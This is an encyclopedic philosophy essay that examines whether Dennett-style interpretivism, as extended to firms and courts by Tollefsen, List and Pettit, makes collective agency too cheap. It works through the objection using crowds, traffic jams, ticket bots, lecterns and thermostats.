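# Does interpretivism make collective agency too cheap?

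## Interpretivism about agency and its extension to groups

Interpretivism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a system has beliefs, desires and agency if an observer can successfully interpret it as having them. The interpretation succeeds if the observer can predict most of what the system does by assuming that it wants certain things and takes the world to be a certain way. Neither what the system is made of nor whether it is conscious settles whether it has beliefs, desires and agency. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the idea for people, animals and machines. Deborah Tollefsen, Christian List and Philip Pettit extended it to groups and concluded that some firms, courts and states are agents in their own right. Critics object that this test would also count crowds, traffic jams and ecosystems as agents, and so make collective agency too easy to attain.

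### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) started from the example of a chess player who wants to predict her computer opponent's next move. She can use three strategies, which he called stances.

In the *physical stance*, the player predicts the machine's move from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. This would require following the input energy through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. Dennett thought this was possible in principle but not in practice, because a computer has too many physical variables. The stance is useful mostly when the machine breaks down. For example, the player can easily predict that a flooded computer won't move its bishop.

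The player who takes the *design stance* ignores the machine's physics and predicts its move from what its builders made it to do. If she has the program, she can work out the move by following its instructions. She can do this at several levels of detail, treating the machine as a set of strategy-generators and consequence-testers, as multipliers and dividers, or as transistors and switches. At every level she assumes that each part works as designed, so her prediction will be wrong if the hardware malfunctions.

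By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict in this way. A player can still ask what the best move would be and expect the computer to make it. This is the *intentional stance*. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) sets out the steps. We decide to treat the system as a rational agent, then work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. Finally, we predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. The chess computer's desires are to achieve checkmate, capture pieces and defend its own. Its beliefs cover the rules and the position on the board, and may include facts about its opponent, such as that she can't see four moves ahead. The player can then predict that the computer will leave her knight alone, because it knows that taking the knight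 would mean losing its rook.

The method is riskier than the other two. It fails if the hardware breaks, or if a weakness in the program makes the computer play a bad move when a good one was available. It often does not single out one move, but it still usefully narrows the options. A typical position allows many legal moves, perhaps half a dozen of them reasonable, and the computer will very probably choose one of those.

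This procedure depends heavily on what "ought" means. By default, Dennett's interpreter credits the system with believing every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually relies mostly on true beliefs. For example, a man may believe something false because he correctly believes that a clever and honest friend told him so. The interpreter also starts by assuming that the system is ideally rational, then revises that assumption downward when the system falls short.

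A person can apply all three stances to the same computer and switch between them without contradiction. She takes the intentional stance to play against it, the design stance to improve its program, and the physical stance to repair it.

### From a method of prediction to a criterion of belief

In the 1971 paper, Dennett presented the intentional stance only as a method. He expressly did not claim that the chess computer *really* has beliefs. One could call the things ascribed to it beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots" without changing the predictions.

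Ten years later Dennett claimed, more strongly, that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". His criterion is that the system's behaviour be "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, which means that there must be many predictions and they must come true with some regularity. The same criterion determines what the system believes, since it believes a given proposition if the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief. Dennett applied this account to thermostats in a minimal sense, but took care to exclude lecterns.

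Dennett did not want this to imply that belief is in the eye of the beholder. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but it is an objective fact whether the stance works. He illustrated this with Martians who know enough physics to predict everything on Wall Street from the particles up, without taking the intentional stance towards human beings. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can calculate the exact motions of his fingers as he dials. They would miss that countless other finger movements, or another broker's, would have had about the same effect on the market. That regularity exists whether or not a Martian looks for it, and it can be described only in terms of what people believe and want. Dennett therefore considered himself both a realist about belief and an "interpretationist".

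Dennett's realism is mild. Nobody is perfectly rational, so no interpretation of a person fits perfectly, and two different interpretations may fit about equally well. He held that when this happens, there is no further fact about which one gives the person's true beliefs.

### The functionalist alternative

The main rival to interpretivism is functionalism, which identifies a belief by its causal role, that is, by what causes it and what it causes in combination with other states. On this view, the belief that it is raining is whatever state responds to evidence of rain and, together with a desire to stay dry, leads its owner to carry an umbrella.

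In *Two theories of group agency*, Strohmaier (2019) explains how functionalists make this exact with a Ramsey sentence. They take a complete theory of beliefs and desires, replace each mental term with a variable, and assert that something fills each variable's place. The clause for the belief that it is raining would begin "there is some state *x* such that *x* responds appropriately to evidence of rain, and *x*, together with other relevant states, leads to carrying an umbrella." Those other states must also be replaced with variables, until no mental terms remain. The resulting sentence doesn't mention neurons, so a state of a computer could fill the role, and perhaps a state of a corporation could too.

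Strohmaier puts the two positions side by side as rival principles:

- **Functionalism:** an entity has beliefs and desires if and only if it has states that play the causal roles of beliefs and desires.
- **Interpretivism:** an entity has beliefs and desires if and only if an ideal interpreter, who knows all of its behaviour and can process that knowledge, would predict the behaviour successfully by ascribing them.

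For simplicity, he leaves out a qualification that an interpretivist might well add to the second principle, namely that the ascription must predict *better* than the other available methods.

Interpretivists and functionalists can disagree about a chess computer. Suppose that one machine keeps a record of where its rook stands, updates it after every move and consults it in choosing the next, while a second machine plays exactly the same moves by looking up each position in an unimaginably large table of stored replies. An interpretivist who judges by the moves has to credit both machines with the belief that the rook is in danger. A functionalist would first examine how each machine works, and may well find no state in the second that plays the role of a belief about the rook.

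Interpretivists give some weight to a system's internal organisation. In a passage from *Group Agency* (2011) that Strohmaier quotes, List and Pettit allow that a system's make-up may provide indirect evidence of how it will perform in new situations, but they hold that the performance itself should determine which attitudes we ascribe. Dennett went further and argued that a system must meet very demanding conditions on its internal organisation to respond to its surroundings in as many ways as a human being does. He even expected that some version of the "language of thought" hypothesis, on which the brain contains sentence-like structures corresponding to beliefs, would prove correct. But he regarded this as a separate empirical claim, because on his view the real pattern in people's behaviour makes them believers, whatever turns out to produce it.

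List and Pettit call themselves functionalists of a kind, and Tollefsen reads them as holding that a group's inner procedures realise its beliefs. Strohmaier considers this a misreading because, in his view, they use "functionalism" in an unusually broad sense that doesn't commit them to inner states, and they clearly endorse the intentional stance. Current work on artificial agents is divided in the same way. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea contrasts approaches on which representing a goal consists in displaying a certain pattern of behaviour with approaches that require real internal representations.

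### Firms and courts as interpretable systems

People often ascribe attitudes to groups. They say, for example, that the Federal Reserve believes interest rates ought to remain low, a case taken from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*. Such remarks can be read as metaphor or as shorthand for the members' opinions. On the second reading, which philosophers call a summative account, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. This account has trouble with cases in which a group's attitudes seem to differ from its members'. *Collective Intentionality* describes politicians who vote for a ban under pressure from their constituents, although none of them personally thinks the ban is right. Because of the vote, observers would probably ascribe to the group a belief that no member holds.

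Tollefsen (2002), in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, argued that certain groups are literally intentional agents, and urged social scientists to accept explanations that appeal to a group's own attitudes. Her argument in *Interpreting Organizations* relies on a form of interpretivism that she developed from Dennett and Donald Davidson, on which something is an intentional agent if and only if it is interpretable. To be interpretable, it must have what she calls a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and which serves as a locus of authority and responsibility. She argued that organisations have such a point of view and are therefore interpretable, which makes them agents. The title of *Organizations as true believers* (Tollefsen 2002) borrows a phrase from Dennett.

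Tollefsen's later book *Groups as Agents* (2015) applies the method to the Ford Motor Company. She suggests that an interpreter who wants to predict how Ford will respond to a rise in petrol prices can ignore what its individual managers are doing. The interpreter can reason from the company's interest in selling cars and from what it has learned about its customers, much as the chess player reasons from the computer's interest in keeping its rook. Attitudes ascribed in this way are "dispositional states of whole systems" (quoted in Strohmaier), not states of some part inside. It is less clear who the interpreter is meant to be. A review of the book points out that Tollefsen seems to have ordinary people in mind, and that ordinary people make mistakes and interpret the same group differently. One way to avoid this problem is to appeal to an ideal interpreter, as Strohmaier's principle does.

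Interpretivists also need to say what counts as a group's behaviour, since a group has no skull to separate inside from outside. Strohmaier proposes that a member's action is part of the group's outward behaviour only if it engages with something outside the group. For example, a department's library team is behaving when it puts books back on the shelves, but its members' discussions about where the books should go are inner mechanism, so an interpretivist should not base her ascriptions on them.

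List and Pettit came to groups by way of a robot. It moves about among cylinders and sets upright any that are lying on their side. An observer ascribes to it a desire that the cylinders stand upright and perceptual beliefs about which ones don't, and she can test the ascription by knocking one over and waiting. Pettit, in a later restatement, adds that the robot must be able to adjust to objects of different sizes and shapes, at different distances and in different directions. From this simple case the two authors drew a general account of agency. As List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates it, an intentional agent is an entity in some environment that meets at least these conditions:

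1. It has *representational states*, which encode how it takes things to be (its beliefs).
2. It has *motivational states*, which encode how it would like things to be (its desires or goals).
3. It has the *capacity to act* on these states, so that it pursues its goals in line with its beliefs.

None of the three conditions mentions a body or a brain, and a court with several judges can meet them all. Its findings of fact and earlier rulings represent how things stand and what the law is, its commitment to deciding cases by that law gives it a goal, and its judgments change what other people do. A lawyer who has never met the judges can often predict the outcome of a case from what the court already accepts. Much of *Group Agency* is about how the members of such a body can keep its joint judgments consistent, since majority votes may produce a contradiction (the "discursive dilemma").

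List supports the step from useful ascription to real agency by pointing to the practice of social scientists. Economists model the firm as a rational actor, and a profit-maximising firm may fit that model better than any human being. Scholars of international relations treated the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. List argues that if such ascriptions are indispensable for explaining what these collectives do, we have a provisional justification for thinking that the collectives really are agents, just as physicists' need for electromagnetic fields is a reason to believe in the fields.

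List has since moved some distance from Dennett. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) treats the success of the intentional stance as an indicator of agency and no longer as its definition. He compares it to a driving licence, which is good evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. Strictly speaking, this is no longer interpretivism, because the strict view holds that there is nothing more to agency than the success of the stance.

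### Group agents and aggregates

A *group agent* is a collective that has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them. One example is a court, which can reach a ruling and act on it even when its judges disagree sharply about the case. List holds that disagreement among members does not count against a group's agency as long as we need to ascribe agency to the group to explain its overall behavior.

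An *aggregate* is a collection whose behaviour is only the sum or side effect of what its members do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people are sitting on the grass when it starts to rain, and they all run to the same shelter. Each person runs because she herself wants to get out of the rain, and would have run had she been alone, even though the crowd moves as one when seen from above.

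Cooperation doesn't by itself turn a collection into a group agent. Workers on strike, or villagers who join in providing a public good, may share intentions and bring about something together, but List still locates the agency in the individuals. He also excludes random collections, such as all the pedestrians on a street at a given moment, because ascribing agency to them wouldn't help explain anything.

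## The objection, premise by premise

The cheapness objection is the charge that interpretivism counts as agents many collectives that plainly are not agents. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If ascribing beliefs and desires to something helps an observer predict it, then it is an agent.
2. Ascribing beliefs and desires to crowds, traffic jams, ecosystems and loosely coupled bots helps an observer predict them.
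3. Crowds, traffic jams, ecosystems and loosely coupled bots are not agents.
4. So premise 1 is false.

Loosely coupled bots are programs that different people run for their own purposes and that affect one another only by changing something they can all read, such as a list of prices.

The argument is valid. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that these collectives are agents, which premise 3 denies, so at least one of the three must be false. The critic rejects premise 1. An interpretivist who wants to keep it has to reject premise 2 or premise 3. Her task is harder than the critic's because a single collective that is predictable in this way but isn't an agent is enough for his objection, so she needs an answer for every collective he can think of.

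Premise 1 is only half of interpretivism. The other half is that every agent is predictable in this way, which a critic can accept. In List's later view, predictive success is evidence of agency, not what agency consists in, so the view doesn't include premise 1. If a traffic jam passed the test, List could call it a false positive, which any imperfect indicator will sometimes produce.

### Four intentional descriptions

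To support premise 2, the critic has to show that the intentional stance works on these collectives as it does on a chess computer. It is easy to describe the collectives as having beliefs and desires.

- A crowd leaving a stadium wants to get out quickly and believes that the north gate is the nearest exit, so it will head for the north gate. If stewards close that gate, the crowd will notice and turn towards the south gate.
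- A traffic jam wants to survive and believes that it is losing cars at the front. It will therefore take in new cars at the back, and so creep backwards along the road for as long as traffic stays heavy.
- An ecosystem of foxes and rabbits wants to keep the two species in balance. When it believes that there are too many rabbits it will produce more foxes, and when rabbits become scarce it will let some of the foxes starve.
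- Twenty bots that resell concert tickets want to sell out before the night of the concert. They believe that buyers are losing interest as the date approaches, so they will lower their prices.

All of these predictions will come true fairly often. In the last example, suppose that each bot has a different owner and that its only rule is to undercut the cheapest ticket on the site by a dollar. Prices will fall as predicted even though none of the bots has any information about the date or buyers' interest.

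Ordinary speech gives premise 2 some support. Broncano-Berrocal observes in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief* that people routinely attribute beliefs to committees, courts and governments, and even to markets and mobs. But this is evidence only that such talk comes naturally. Someone who says "the market believes interest rates will fall" has often just looked at bond prices and is summarizing them, whereas premise 2 requires that the ascription help her predict something.

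Premise 3 rests mostly on intuition. Hardly anyone would try to reason with a traffic jam or blame it for making them late. A critic can add that the four collectives are only aggregates. The crowd, for example, heads for the north gate because each person in it wants to go home. This gives the premise some support but doesn't establish it, since a court's behaviour also results from what its judges do.

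It takes very little for people to count as doing something together, and that is no cause for worry. Any random collection of taxpayers together pays a certain sum, and one can say so while holding that only the individuals are agents. Agency seems to matter more. In *Groups as Agents*, Tollefsen argues that some groups can be morally responsible, or at least accountable, for what they do, as people take BP to be for its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. If being an agent is a step towards being open to blame, it matters whether a crowd is an agent.

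### Which premise each reply attacks

Interpretivists and their sympathisers have five main replies, which attack the argument at different points.

| Reply | Central claim | Premise under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Ascribed attitudes must shorten the description of what the collective does | 2, once premise 1 has a stricter test |
| Rationality constraints | A collective's attitudes must fit the facts, one another and its actions | 2, once premise 1 has a stricter test |
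| Robustness under intervention | A collective must keep pursuing its goal by other means when circumstances change | 2, once premise 1 has a stricter test |
| Inner organisation | A collective must also be organised inside in the right way | 1 |
| Graded agency | Agency comes in degrees, and these collectives have a little of it | 3 |

The ticket bots show how the replies differ. An interpretivist who relies on compression asks how many bits the intentional description saves over the *member-level baseline*, which is the best prediction available from the members and their interactions without ascribing attitudes to the group. The one-dollar rule and the opening prices already predict every later price, so adding that the bots want to sell out saves no bits.

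Someone who relies on rationality constraints would look for behaviour that doesn't fit the ascribed attitudes. Suppose an interpreter says the bots want to earn as much as possible. A rational seller with that desire would stop cutting prices once buyers outnumbered tickets, but the bots would keep undercutting one another.

Testing robustness requires changing the situation. If the site banned price cuts, a seller who wanted to sell out might advertise, or offer seats in pairs. The bots have no other way to pursue the supposed goal, so they would leave their prices unchanged.

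All of these replies depend on what it means for an ascription to "help" an observer. If any successful prediction counts as help, premise 2 is true, but interpretivists never accepted premise 1 in that sense, and Dennett's criterion already required many reliable predictions. On a stricter reading, premise 1 may well be true, but the bots fail the test, so premise 2 is false. An interpretivist can therefore accuse the critic of using "help" in two senses.

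However, she can't make the test too strict. If no firm or court could pass it, she would have answered the objection by giving up group agents altogether. Each test therefore has to exclude the jam and admit the court. It may also work better for some of the four collectives than for others.

Defenders of the reply from inner organisation concede more. They admit that premise 1 is false as it stands and add a second condition, for example that some part of the system must store the system's goal and guide its behaviour. The ticket bots fail this condition, since no file or message among them records the aim of selling out. But defenders of this reply have accepted the critic's conclusion and moved much closer to functionalism. A strict interpretivist can't give this reply, because she holds that predictable behaviour is all there is to agency.

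Defenders of the graded view can accept both premises 1 and 2. On this view, the bots are agents to a very slight degree, a firm to a greater degree, and a human being to a much greater degree still. Defenders then have to explain why premise 3 seemed obvious. They could say that people deny agency to traffic jams just as they call a glass empty when a few drops remain.

### Why collectives make the problem worse

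The critic gets one awkward case from a single object, such as a thermostat, but a great many from a collection of objects, because any selection of its members is also a collection.

Among *n* bots there are 2ⁿ possible selections, since each bot is either in or out. Leaving out the empty selection and the *n* selections that contain only one bot gives the number of possible groups of two or more:

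2ⁿ − *n* − 1

A set of 20 bots has 1,048,576 − 20 − 1 = 1,048,555 subsets with at least two members. Each bot belongs to 524,287 of these subsets. Adding one more bot raises the total to 2,097,130, slightly more than double.

Each subset is a candidate agent, and huge numbers of them would pass a loose version of the interpretivist's test. The description "wants to sell out before the concert" predicts the behavior of any seven of the ticket bots about as well as that of all twenty. An interpretivist who accepts the twenty as an agent has no obvious reason to reject the seven, or another seven that share six members with them. There can also be more groups than the formula counts, because the same people can make up two different groups. The twelve members of a town council might also be the town choir's only members, and the council and the choir would want different things.

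The transistors in a chess computer also form an astronomical number of subsets, but an arbitrary handful of them does nothing that would tempt anyone to ascribe beliefs to it. The members of a crowd, however, already have beliefs and desires, so their joint behaviour will tend to look purposeful whichever of them an observer picks out. For example, an observer could say that the group of left-handed passengers on a morning train to London wants to get there and believes that the train will take it there, and could correctly predict that the group will stay on board until the train arrives. The prediction succeeds because each passenger wants to get to London.

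Interpretivists also have a stronger alternative to rule out when a group's members are themselves interpretable. The alternatives to treating a thermostat as a believer are the design stance and the physical stance. With a crowd, we can also take the intentional stance toward the people in it. So even if talk of beliefs and desires helps us predict the crowd, that doesn't show whether those beliefs and desires belong to the crowd or to its members.

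### Too many agents and too many interpretations

The cheapness objection is easy to confuse with another complaint about interpretivism, that two interpretations of the same system may fit it equally well. Dennett accepted that this can happen. According to the review of *Groups as Agents*, this possibility is troubling because someone who asks whether Ford believes it should lower the prices of its SUVs wants an answer that doesn't depend on which interpreter she asks.

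That complaint is about what an agent believes and wants, while the cheapness objection is about which things are agents. Either problem can arise without the other. Suppose one observer says the ticket bots want to sell out before the concert, and another says they want to drive rival sellers off the site. Both predict falling prices. They disagree about the bots' desires but agree, perhaps wrongly, that the twenty bots together form an agent. Now suppose exactly one set of beliefs and desires best fits a traffic jam. This would settle what the jam believed if it believed anything, but the critic would still deny that it had any beliefs.

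Appealing to an ideal interpreter helps with conflicting interpretations, but it may worsen the problem of counting too many groups as agents. Human observers will never examine more than a few of the 1,048,555 groups of two or more that twenty bots can form. An ideal interpreter could examine them all, and would find every one whose behaviour happened to fit some set of beliefs and desires.

### From interpretable groups to groups that believe

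Proponents of the cheapness objection grant that ascribing attitudes to groups is useful, and infer that agency must require more. One can also object from the opposite side, accepting interpretivism about individuals but denying that it makes any group a believer. This second objection targets Tollefsen's reasoning, in a form called the Argument From Interpretationism ("interpretationism" is another word for interpretivism). The first premise is that a system is a genuine believer if its behaviour is reliably predictable from the intentional stance. The second is that the behaviour of groups is reliably predictable in this way. The conclusion is that groups are genuine believers.

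This argument has an obvious appeal for defenders of group belief. Sceptics often say that groups lack genuine belief because they feel no conviction, adopt views because those views suit their aims, and can change their views at will by taking a vote. If being a believer requires only predictable behaviour, defenders can ignore all of these points.

A sceptic can challenge either of the argument's two steps. Against the second, she can say that an observer who seems to be predicting a group may really be predicting some of its members. In an example of Tollefsen's, the Navy's published rules of engagement explain why it sometimes fires on ships during a blockade, since they require it to fire on anyone it believes to have hostile intent. The sceptic would reply that the observer is predicting the senior officers. She might compare the Navy to a car. Other drivers can reliably predict that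 the car will stop at red lights and speed up when the road clears, but nobody concludes that it has beliefs, because its driver is responsible for what it does. The sceptic's general claim is that when a distinct system Y is responsible for X's behaviour, anyone who predicts X is really predicting Y.

The other challenge is to the first step, the claim that reliable predictability is enough for belief. Even when observers do apply the intentional stance to the group itself, Dennett also required that the stance give them predictive power they didn't already have. An observer who knows what Ford's executives believe and want can already predict that they will discount large vehicles when petrol prices rise, so ascribing the same beliefs and desires to Ford doesn't help her predict anything more.

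Both challenges seem easiest to apply to groups led by a few people, but a sceptic can extend them to groups that decide by consensus. An observer probably can't predict what such a group will do unless she knows a lot about the members' aims and beliefs, and then she can predict it from those aims and beliefs.

Behaviour may also fail to distinguish believing something from merely *accepting* it, that is, going along with it for some purpose. A driver who wants to reach the bank and turns left may believe that the bank is on the left, or may only be accepting this for now. The prediction about Ford works equally well if Ford merely accepts that its customers will avoid large vehicles. Tollefsen has suggested that accepting something involves believing it to some degree, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that people accept claims for the sake of argument without believing them at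 all. The distinction raises a problem for group belief in particular, but it does not help answer the cheapness objection, because saying that a traffic jam accepts things and acts on them is as odd as saying that it believes them.

If the two challenges about prediction worked, they would leave no group agents at all. Anyone who understood the members could ignore the group. That would help by undermining premise 2 for the crowd and the ticket bots, but it would also undermine it for Ford, the Navy and every court.

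The best answer is that the same reasoning would also imply that individual people have no beliefs. A driver is separate from his car and can walk away from it, whereas officers are part of the Navy. If a system's beliefs always belonged to the parts responsible for its behaviour, a woman's beliefs would belong to her brain. The sceptic may reply that officers have beliefs and neurons don't. This is a real difference, but she still has to explain why a whole can't have beliefs if its parts have some too.

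The requirement of new predictive power has a similar weakness, because it is unclear what predictive power an observer "already" has. If it includes every prediction possible in principle, then Dennett's Martians, who can predict a stockbroker's behavior from his particles, would gain nothing by ascribing beliefs to him, and he wouldn't be a believer. If it includes only the predictions the observer can actually make, some groups meet the requirement. Suppose a housing cooperative decides everything by consensus, and its minutes show that it has turned down every loan for twenty years. A new accountant who has never met the residents can predict that it will turn down the next one, even if most of the residents who made the earlier decisions have moved away. Tollefsen is most interested in groups like this, whose settled ways of making decisions outlast changes in membership.

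The sceptic could say that the residents must believe in following the cooperative's policy, and that this belief is what makes them predictable. She would say the same of naval officers who personally think they shouldn't fire but do because the rules require it. That may be right, but the accountant predicted what the residents would do from the cooperative's policy, with no independent knowledge of them.

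Her method won't always work. If members know that the group will combine their votes by a procedure that keeps its judgments consistent, they may have a reason to misreport their views to get the result they want. An outsider who has studied only the group's past judgments could then predict its judgments wrongly when the members' incentives change.

This answer also makes it harder to exclude a traffic jam. If the accountant may ignore the residents because she doesn't know them, a pilot above a motorway may ignore the drivers for the same reason, and predict that the jam will keep moving backwards. To count the cooperative as an agent but not the jam, an interpretivist has to say how much knowledge of the members the rival prediction may be based on.

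## Lecterns and thermostats

In *True Believers*, Dennett uses a lectern to raise the question of what an ascription of beliefs and desires has to improve on. He points out that one could treat the lectern in his lecture room as a fully rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. An agent with that belief and that desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If this makes the lectern an intentional system (his term for anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts), then anything is one.

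Dennett answered that the ascription adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. We could just as well have said that it hates its spot but believes that someone has glued it to the floor. The chess player, by contrast, uses the rules and the board to work out what the computer believes and wants before she knows its move, and she could be wrong.

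Attributing beliefs to a group is sometimes no better than attributing them to the lectern. For example, if someone watches a crowd leave by the north gate and only then says that the crowd believed this gate was nearest, they have not predicted anything.

### The thermostat and its switch

A thermostat is a harder case because ascribing beliefs and desires to it does help us predict what it will do. Suppose a homeowner assumes that her thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and that it believes the room is at 17. She can work out that it will turn on the boiler, even if she has never seen it do so.

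An engineer can make the same prediction from the design stance. He knows the thermostat contains a switch that closes when the temperature falls below the setting. That knowledge lets him work out everything the homeowner can work out from beliefs and desires, and also helps him predict what will happen if the contacts corrode. Dennett called the intentional description of a thermostat a "handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people who don't understand the mechanism.

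But whether someone needs to describe a system as having beliefs and desires depends on that person's abilities. Dennett conceded that even the cleverest engineers slip into talk of wanting and believing when they deal with something as complex as a space probe. If their need for such talk made the probe a believer, it would be a believer for one engineer and not for a cleverer one. Dennett could not accept this, so he had to find a difference between thermostats and people in the systems themselves.

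He found it in how richly a system is connected to its surroundings. A simple thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so it is too generous to credit it with even half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. The same control mechanism, connected to different devices, would regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. The thermostat's "belief" is about a particular boiler only because an installer connected the two.

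Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. Its designers give it an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people, and an ear so that occupants can tell it how cold they are. They add some geography, so that it can infer that it is probably somewhere cold when it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. They also let it choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

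The improved thermostat has several ways of coming to believe that the house is cold, and several ways of acting on that belief. It is much harder to put to another use, because its knowledge of fuel dealers and Canadian winters would not help it control a train. As its designers add connections, fewer interpretations of its internal states make sense of what it does, until in practice only one is left. If someone moved it to new surroundings, it would register the change and adjust, whereas the simple thermostat would carry on as before.

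Dennett thought that no single step in this series marks the start of real representation, which is one source of the view that agency comes in degrees. But the additions also change how well the design stance works compared with the intentional stance. Suppose the improved thermostat has ten ways of learning that the house is cold and ten things it can do about it. A list that pairs each way of learning with each response has a hundred entries. An engineer might cut this to twenty by finding one internal state that all ten inputs can switch on and that can trigger all ten responses. That state would be very like a belief that the house is cold.

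### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wanted to turn this difference into a rule. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he asked why we should ever explain an animal's movements by its wants and thoughts, given that chemical explanations go deeper and can be more precise. Bennett thought that Dennett sometimes answered that we often don't know the chemistry, and often seemed to answer that we are free to look at the animal however we like. The second answer also allows us to attribute wants and thoughts to thermostats. Bennett preferred to say that intentional explanations bring together behaviours that a chemist would see as unconnected. His *unity condition* is that intentional concepts are legitimate only when they unify otherwise disparate episodes.

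A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. Here one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so we have no reason to mention wants or thoughts. Another animal might find food by various smells and sounds, and get it by running, swimming, climbing or killing. These episodes have no stimulus or movement in common, but in each the animal can do something that will bring it food, and does it. We can't describe what unites them without the concept of getting food, and this entitles us to say that the animal wants food.

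Bennett had to allow for mistakes, since an animal that eats flies may snap at a bit of bark blown past by the wind. He therefore included situations that only seem to the animal's senses like ones where it could get food. In each of these, the animal moves in a way that would probably get it food if the situation were what it seemed.

A simple thermostat fails the unity condition because a single rule about temperature and a switch covers everything it does. Bennett still ranked it above a vending machine, because a thermostat does something as a means to a goal, whereas a vending machine does nothing to get coins into itself.

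In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) replied that one theorist's unifying concept is another's "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms". A tropism is an automatic response to a stimulus. Anyone who dislikes saying that an animal wants food can instead give a long list of its responses: this smell makes it run, that sound makes it climb, and so on. Dennett also denied that any system, human or otherwise, responds perfectly to reasons. He saw only differences of degree between engineers who adopt whatever design happens to occur to them and engineers who have brilliant insights into why one design is better.

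He was right that someone can always write such a list afterwards. But if the animal now smells food underground, we can use the hypothesis that it wants food to predict that it will dig, which we can't do with only a list of what it has done so far. The prediction requires some reason to expect the pattern to continue. Bennett offered two: evolution may have preserved the animal's various mechanisms because they get food, or the animal may be able to learn which movements bring food. Dennett accepted both. Their remaining disagreement is whether a thermostat is a very poor intentional system or not one at all.

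### Physicists from Mars

Dennett takes his Martian physicists from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. To the Martians, we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. If the engineer's superior method shows that the thermostat has no beliefs, the Martians' superior method seems to show that we have none either.

Dennett replied by pointing to the patterns that the Martians would miss, and by describing a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She says that the caller is coming home early with the boss, and asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but he has to calculate everything that happens on the way, including the braking that prevents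 a collision five miles from the house. The Earthling's success with so little information would look like magic to the Martian.

Dennett noticed a flaw in the story. A Martian who competes with an Earthling already treats him as someone with beliefs and a desire to win. He thought the flaw was revealing because beings who communicate and make predictions can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and one another.

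In the story, the Earthling got the same result as the Martian from far less information, so accuracy isn't the only thing that counts. The story doesn't show that the intentional stance was needed to predict the car's arrival, because the Martian predicted it too. But he missed the more general fact that the car would probably have arrived whichever roads the driver took.

### Stich on bad arithmetic and puppets

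Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, doubted that we predict people by assuming they are rational. An ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which no person does. Suppose a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change. Under Dennett's method, we would first look for an unusual belief or desire, such as a belief that a quarter is worth 23 cents or a desire to cheat. Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't very good at sums yet. But an ideally rational system can't be bad at sums, so if we took the ideal strictly, we would have to give up that ordinary explanation.

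Stich considered a softer version of the view, in which we start from the ideal and then allow for particular weaknesses of memory and reasoning. He preferred this version but quoted Dennett's worry that fixing a permitted level of error would be like adding a rule to chess that a game with up to *k* illegal moves is still legal.

The softer version can answer Stich's example, but it again makes agency too easy to attribute unless the interpreter specifies the weaknesses in advance. If she can invent them afterwards, she can say that the lectern wants to stand by the window but keeps forgetting to go. By contrast, what we already know about children's arithmetic leads us to expect the boy to make further mistakes, and more of them with larger sums.

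Stich also used a concession by Dennett, who had allowed that we might discover that some "people" are puppets remotely controlled by Martians, and that this would upset our view of them as believers. Yet the discovery wouldn't make the puppets any less predictable from the intentional stance. Stich concluded that the concept of belief that matters to morality can't be a concept of mere predictability.

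An interpretivist can reply that the discovery gives us a new rival method of prediction. Once we know about the Martians, we can predict the puppets from what the Martians want, and ascribing beliefs to the puppets themselves may add nothing. This reply works well if the Martians use the puppets to collect rocks. It works less well if they make each puppet live exactly like an ordinary accountant, since the easiest way to predict what it does would still be to treat it as an accountant.

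### Useful, better than its rivals, or indispensable

Dennett's wording shifts between three tests. He says that the intentional stance works "at least a little bit" even in the worst cases, that it predicts intentional systems "most efficiently" (a phrase Stich quotes), and that some patterns can be described "only from that stance".

An ascription is *useful* if some observer predicts better with it than without it. This test is very easy to pass. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, and this way of thinking helped the electrician protect a water pump.

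An ascription *beats the available rivals* if no other method at hand predicts as much from the same information with as little effort. To apply this test, we have to name the rivals and specify the information. Which method does better is then a matter of fact that doesn't depend on who is asking.

An ascription is *indispensable* if nobody could do without it, however much they knew. Nozick's Martians show that no ascription is indispensable for predicting single events. In reply, Dennett claims only that ascriptions are indispensable for describing patterns.

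| System | Is the ascription useful? | Does it beat the available rivals? | Is it indispensable for predicting single events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lectern | No | No | No |
| Simple thermostat | Yes, to its owner | No, the switch predicts as much | No |
| Chess computer | Yes | Yes, for its opponent during a game | No |
| Person | Yes | Yes | No |

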